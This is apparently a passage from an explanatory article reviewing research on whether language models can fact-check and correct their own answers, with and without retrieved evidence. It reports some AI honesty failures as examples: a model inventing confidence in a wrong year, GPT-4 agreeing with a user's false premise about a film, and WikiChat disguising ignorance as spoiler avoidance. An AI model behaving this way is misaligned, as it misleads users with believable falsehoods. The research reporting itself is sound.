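The scores rose, but the models also abandoned many correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three quarters of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with more than a quarter. This looks more like guessing again than remembering a fact. The exam excludes questions that leading models could answer when it was created, so a model's first choice may be worse than a random one, and almost any change could help. The gains for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite are statistically significant, but they may not carry over to questions users normally ask.

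### More reasoning, more confident mistakes

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they often question and revise their own ideas. Much of the self-criticism therefore happens before the user or the surrounding program sees a draft. Zhao and his co-authors tested whether more of this reasoning improves factual accuracy in 14 models without access to search. They counted correct and incorrect answers separately because a model could also decline to answer.

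Some reasoning was better than none, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, including GPT-5. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points between the low and medium reasoning settings. The high setting more than doubled the amount of reasoning but did not raise accuracy further.

Longer reasoning often produced more false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer, so the extra reasoning mostly led the model to guess more often rather than change correct answers to wrong ones.

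In one example, gpt-oss-20b has to state from memory when a researcher received an honour. With little reasoning, it gives up. With more, it first writes "maybe in 2005", then refers to a CV and a website that it can't open, and later writes "I am fairly sure it's 2005". It has found no new evidence, and the year is wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

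Two models, Grok-3 mini and a small DeepSeek model, made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often. On SimpleQA, about nine in ten of the errors they avoided became refusals, and about one in ten became correct answers.

ChatGPT's newer models may be better at detecting when they lack information. Storing more facts would raise the limit on what they can check from memory, but longer reasoning alone would not.

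### Training a model to check its own facts

A model that can't recall the right answer can learn to refuse instead of giving a wrong one. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train models to do this with a method called VeriFY. They build training examples in which the model answers a question, answers a related checking question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If the two answers to the original question agree, the example ends with that answer. If they conflict, it ends with a refusal.

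A more capable model generates the checking questions, and another model judges whether the answers agree. The researchers keep only examples where the answers agree and the first answer is correct, or where they conflict and the first answer is wrong. Training therefore uses outside help, but afterwards the model does the whole check by itself.

The table shows results for one version of the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. All figures are percentages of questions.

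| Model | Correct: before → after | Wrong: before → after | Declined: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.3 | 22.0 → 9.7 | 0.9 → 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 60.9 | 32.2 → 9.8 | 0.8 → 29.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 75.0 | 14.8 → 10.1 | 5.3 → 15.0 |

All three models gave fewer wrong answers, but none gave more correct ones. They had learned to recognise many of their errors without learning the missing facts. This can still be worthwhile for a chatbot, since "I don't know" is usually less harmful than a believable mistake.

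A simpler method is to have the model answer each question several times and decline if the answers disagree. With Gemma-2-9B, this method got 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong, close to VeriFY's result. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced wrong answers to 2.1%, but correct answers fell to 58.4%. The better choice depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a refusal.

A model trained on examples that contain mistakes could learn to make those mistakes as well as check for them. Altinisik and colleagues therefore leave the false answers in the text for the model to react to, but don't train it to reproduce them.

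Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) show in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* what can happen without this precaution. They trained six open models on factual questions with a common method that rewards the whole reasoning text whenever the final answer is correct. In their illustration, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, takes that back, and then gives Mount Everest as its answer, so the reward also strengthens the claim about Arizona.

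After training, the models picked their own earlier false claims more often in multiple-choice questions. The average increase was 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for false claims on questions that weren't part of the training. Retracting a claim changed the average score by only about 0.08 points. The models also became less likely to decline to answer questions about these claims.

Multiple-choice questions don't measure how often a model would repeat such a claim in conversation. The effect also comes from training, not from criticising a draft for one user. But developers who train models on self-corrections need to check the reasoning for false statements as well as the final answers.

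## Self-criticism with retrieved evidence

A model that never learned someone's birthday can still correct it if a program puts a page with the date into the prompt. The critic doesn't have to remember the fact, only to compare a claim with a text. Retrieved evidence e also raises the earlier limit on how much a revised reply r can contain about the correct answer A:

I(A; r) ≤ I(A; M, e)

Replies can still fall well short of this limit. In their Stanford lecture *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lam and Semnani cite a January 2025 BBC report on AI assistants that use retrieved articles. The assistants had altered or invented 13% of the quotes they attributed to BBC articles.

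### Checking a reply claim by claim

In one test conversation, GPT-4 wrote that Novak Djokovic's victory in 2023 gave him "a total of 11 Australian Open titles". The correct number is ten. A system that checks replies claim by claim would handle this in four steps:

1. Split the reply into short claims.
2. Search for passages about each claim.
3. Judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
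4. Rewrite the reply, correcting or removing the claims without support.

Each step can fail. GPT-4's sentence begins "With this victory", so the statement split from it has to specify which victory, or the search may return a page about an earlier year, when Djokovic had fewer titles. The search may also miss the right page, and even with the right page, the critic can misjudge it. Lam and Semnani give F1 scores from 2023 for deciding whether a paragraph supports a statement: about 67% for a specially trained LLaMA model and 83.2% for ChatGPT. When the model corrects the number of titles, it may also drop or change something true.

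If the steps succeed independently with probabilities s, r, j and w, then

chance of fixing a false claim = s · r · j · w

With 90% at every step, the system fixes only 66% of false claims.

### ChatGPT with and without a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a search engine helps when ChatGPT criticises its own answers. ChatGPT first answers a question from memory, reasoning step by step. The next prompt is "What's the problem with the above answer?" ChatGPT checks whether the answer is the right type, such as a name for a "who" question, and then writes Google queries to check whether it is true. For each query, the program returns up to 400 characters from the top page. ChatGPT can correct its answer up to three times.

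The version without search uses the same prompt, but ChatGPT writes the "evidence" itself. The table shows word-overlap F1 scores on 500 questions from each set.

| Questions | First answer | Criticism without search | Criticism with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| Average gain | | 2.3 | 7.7 |

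Search accounts for about 70% of the gain. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, criticism without search gained nothing on average, while criticism with search gained 5.6 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to criticism without search, because the model has to invent search results, which may cause errors that a simpler prompt would avoid.

Kamoi and colleagues' objection that an earlier search might have helped the first answer just as much doesn't seem to apply here, at least with this search tool. Gou and colleagues also tested ReAct, in which ChatGPT searches while working out its answer. ReAct averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.1 for answers from memory. Criticism with search then raised the ReAct answers to 68.0 and the answers from memory to 69.8. On HotpotQA, though, criticism with search didn't improve the ReAct answers.

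Search also made ChatGPT better at judging its own answers. On HotpotQA, it judged correctly 76.5% of the time with search, compared with 54.0% for a simpler true-or-false prompt without search. On TriviaQA, it was right 88.2% of the time with search, but approving every answer would have scored 86.4%.

In one of the paper's success stories, ChatGPT replaced an answer that was already correct. It was asked which screenwriter with credits for *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. It answered David Diamond, then searched and changed this to David Weissman, the reference answer. But the retrieved text names both men as writers of both films.

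The opposite also happened. When ChatGPT named the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, the search results showed that he had retired in 2021 and who had replaced him. ChatGPT updated its answer and lost points because the dataset still had the old name. Gou and colleagues checked a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand and attributed 49% of those remaining after criticism with search to ambiguous, wrong or outdated reference answers. Hallucinations made up 36% of the failures before criticism and 7% after it. In another 10% of the later failures, criticism had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

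### WikiChat, a chatbot that checks its own memory

Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, applied claim-by-claim checking to conversation, with the English Wikipedia as the source. One model carries out seven stages for each reply:

1. It writes a search query and notes whether the user needs recent information or a particular year.
2. It picks out the relevant points from three retrieved passages.
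3. It writes a separate reply from memory.
4. It splits that reply into claims, and the program retrieves two passages for each.
5. It judges whether the passages support each claim, and only supported claims survive.
6. It drafts a new reply from the retrieved points and the surviving claims.
7. It criticises this draft and rewrites it.

In the last stage, the model explains its view of the draft and scores it from 0 to 100 for relevance, naturalness, avoiding repetition and getting the timing right. It doesn't check the draft against the evidence again. The main factual check comes in stage 5 and covers only the claims from memory.

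GPT-4 played the users in the main test, which covered popular, obscure and recent topics. Crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim in the chatbots' replies. The last column shows how many claims from memory passed WikiChat's own check. All figures are percentages of claims.

| Topics | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat with GPT-4 | Claims from memory that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 94.9 | 98.8 | 80.1 |
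| Obscure | 56.0 | 94.6 | 55.4 |
| Recent | 47.5 | 98.5 | 43.8 |
| All | 66.1 | 97.3 | 61.7 |

WikiChat reached 97.3% accuracy while making more claims per reply than GPT-4, 3.6 compared with 2.5. That is about 3.5 supported claims per reply, compared with 1.7 for GPT-4. About 27% of WikiChat's claims came from memory and passed the check, and the rest came from the first search.

The check seems too strict on popular topics. It passed 80.1% of claims there, but the crowd workers found support for 94.9% of the claims GPT-4 wrote on its own. The same prompt produced both sets of replies, so if their quality was similar, the check rejected at least 15% of the true claims. One likely reason is that the model had only two passages per claim, while the researchers searched all of Wikipedia before counting a claim as unsupported.

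The final round of self-criticism had a much smaller effect than the search and the claim check. It raised the ratings for relevance, naturalness and amount of information by 0.1 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and raised correct timing by 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points. GPT-4 gave these ratings, using nearly the same criteria the model had just used to rewrite the draft. Semnani and colleagues also trained a small LLaMA model to imitate WikiChat without the written criticism and with the last two stages merged, and saw no drop in accuracy or conversational quality. They suggest that a model may need the refinement step only when it works from prompts, without special training.

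Forty people then chatted about recent topics with either WikiChat or GPT-4. WikiChat's claims were 97.9% accurate and GPT-4's 42.9%, but their average ratings were much closer, at 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5. Many users didn't notice the errors. In one chat, GPT-4 described the film *Reality* as a thriller about a virtual reality game. When the user asked whether it was about a whistleblower, GPT-4 agreed and made the character a whistleblower inside the game.

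The checks are slow and expensive. According to Lam and Semnani, each reply takes 5 + n + c model queries, where n is the number of passages the first search returns and c is the number of claims in the reply from memory. A typical reply takes about ten. WikiChat took 26.6 seconds per reply, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4, and each claim cost 28 times as much.

### FactCorrector and long answers

FactCorrector, an IBM system, corrects answers that another model or a person wrote, so it tests correction with evidence but not self-criticism in the strict sense. In *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), the system retrieves three Google results for each claim. A language model then estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict each claim, and a program combines the estimates.

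In simplified form, suppose that a claim starts with even odds, one reliable passage supports it with probability 0.9, and another contradicts it with probability 0.8. Then

odds that the claim is true = (0.9 / 0.1) · (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25

This corresponds to a probability of 69%. The program labels a claim true above 50%, false below 50%, and unverified at exactly 50%. A claim stays at 50% if no passage bears on it. The model that rewrites the answer receives the false claims with all the passages connected to them, including those the program found for other claims. It also receives a list of unverified claims to remove.

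One test uses 183 biographies written by ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of supported claims before and after different models revised the biographies. In the fourth column, the model revised the whole text all at once, using pages found by a search for the original question.

| Revising model | Before | From memory | With pages on the question | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 76 | 93 | 91 |
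| Mixtral 8x22B | 64 | 72 | 86 | 87 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 72 | 71 | 79 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 33 | 79 | 75 |

As in CRITIC, evidence mattered far more than the request to revise. But claim-by-claim checking clearly outperformed the single prompt with only one of the four models.

Revision from memory worked much better on VELI5, a set of explanations adapted from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Users wrote half of the answers, and a model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. FactCorrector raised the share of supported claims from 62–78%, depending on the model, to 82–97%. Revision from memory raised it to 72–95%, and did slightly better than FactCorrector with Granite. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar Reddit posts in training.

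FactCorrector changed the score very little on answers to history questions, where typically more than 89% of the claims already had support. The paper reports that all the other methods made these answers worse, but its results show that one of them, RAC, clearly raised the score with gpt-oss-120b. RAC corrects each claim using only the documents found for that claim.

### How much true content survives

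A revision can raise the share of supported claims even if it discards many correct ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had people examine FactCorrector's revisions of 30 VELI5 answers, which averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each.

| | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| **Incorrect claims** | |
| Corrected | 67.4% |
| Not corrected, or not fully | 26.4% |
| **Correct claims** | |
| Preserved | 60.9% |
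| Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Not preserved | 27.7% |

On average, a revision fixed about 1.6 false claims and lost about 1.2 true ones. The model may have left out a lost claim rather than made it false. If we still count each loss as harm, the break-even point from the earlier formula is 0.674 / (0.674 + 0.277), or 71% correct claims. This is a rough guide, because the sample is small and the results varied a lot between answers.

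A second test used 100 single claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. All the claims were true, so the right response was to leave them alone. An outside model compared the versions and judged that FactCorrector kept the meaning of 60% of the claims with Llama 3.3 70B and 97% with the smallest Granite model. The single-prompt revision that did so well on the biographies kept only 6% to 29%. Some of its changes may have been harmless additions, but it evidently tends to write a new text instead of repairing the old one. Checking each claim may therefore help more by preserving correct text than by improving accuracy.

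### Missing, false and loosely related evidence

When the search finds nothing useful, the safest reply is that there isn't enough evidence. ChatGPT first answered that Americans won 22 of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics, but the correct number is 21. In CRITIC, it then ran several searches, including some limited to Wikipedia, the Olympic website and Britannica. It found only that the United States had won 231 medals in all, so it changed its answer to "Not enough evidence".

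WikiChat found nothing relevant in 12.7% of its turns with GPT-4, and in nearly one in five on obscure or recent topics. In those turns, the program skips the drafting stage and passes "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the final round of criticism, which adapts it to the conversation. This can obscure the admission. When asked about ethical dilemmas in the film *M3GAN*, WikiChat replied that the film does raise ethical questions about AI, but that it didn't want to "spoil the plot". Semnani and colleagues present this as an example of the chatbot admitting that it doesn't know, but a user would probably think it knew the answer and was avoiding spoilers.

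Evidence can also be true but out of date. In an example from Lam and Semnani, a chatbot in a March 2023 conversation is given a December 2022 article about the Golden Globe nominations for *House of the Dragon*. The chatbot first reports correctly that the series won, then adds that it "is expected to win" in January 2023. To address this, WikiChat includes the current date in every prompt.

FactCorrector can give a passage from an unreliable source a lower starting probability of being true, so that the passage has less influence on the verdict. Someone still has to decide which sources deserve less trust. WikiChat avoids this decision by treating Wikipedia as correct.

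A critic may also read too much into an only loosely relevant passage. One HotpotQA question asks whether Badly Drawn Boy, a solo musician, or the band Wolf Alice has more instruments per person. ChatGPT found a list of four musicians who had played with Badly Drawn Boy and concluded that his ratio was 4 to 1. It then found a list of Wolf Alice's four members and decided that their ratio was 1 to 1. Its revised answer was correct, so a score based on the final answer counts this as a success, even though ChatGPT reasoned that Wolf Alice had "four people and one instrument".

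ChatGPT can change a correct answer even when the retrieved evidence clearly supports it. When asked in which city the Tennessee Volunteers' football conference is based, it correctly answered Birmingham, and the search confirmed this. But it then treated the question as being about where the team plays, and changed the answer to Knoxville.

### Grounded but unhelpful replies

A chatbot can stay faithful to its sources and still converse poorly. Semnani and colleagues compared WikiChat with Atlas, a retrieval system whose claims were 88.8% accurate but which scored only 2.8 out of 5 for informativeness. Atlas answered a question about an actress's notable roles with "She has a YouTube channel."

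In *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the correct source passage in the prompt and had it revise its own dialogue replies. A separate program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it followed the passage, and ChatGPT revised only the replies that scored below 0.5. With one prompt, the researchers asked ChatGPT only to revise the reply using the source, and with the other, they asked it to pick out the important names in the passage first.

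| Conversations about | First reply | Simple revision | Names first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia topics | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Naming what to look for helped in all three datasets, without any written criticism of the draft. For films, however, similarity to the human replies (ROUGE-L) fell from 13.4 to 10.0. People chatting about a film don't often recite facts about it. Jang and colleagues cite a study in which the source fully supported only about 16% of the human replies in this dataset. A gate that requires support for every remark would send most of those replies back. It would make more sense to check only the factual claims in a reply and allow opinions and small talk, as long as the chatbot doesn't make up personal experiences.

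### When the same model corrects and scores

In most of the FactCorrector experiments, the same model helped correct the answers and score them. If it misinterprets a passage during correction, it may make the same error during scoring, and the wrong revision may then count as an improvement. The program also keeps a revision only if this score goes up, so some of the gain comes from selection. Jang and colleagues' dialogue test has a similar weakness, because it uses the same score to choose which replies to revise and to report the results.

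The scores depended heavily on which model did the scoring. The original VELI5 answers were the same in every run, but 78% of their claims were rated as supported when Llama was the scorer and only 62% when gpt-oss-120b was. That 16-point gap isn't much smaller than FactCorrector's average improvement of 21 points.

The VELI5 benchmark has a related problem because FactCorrector wrote its reference corrections. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used these corrections to train a small model that corrects an answer in a single query. The full system compares every claim with every passage, so it needs about 300 queries for ten claims with three passages each. The small model improved the VELI5 answers, but on the biographies it only slightly raised or lowered the share of supported claims.

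Human judgement is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. For WikiChat's main test, Semnani and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 5,974 claims and checked by hand those that couldn't be decided from the retrieved passages.
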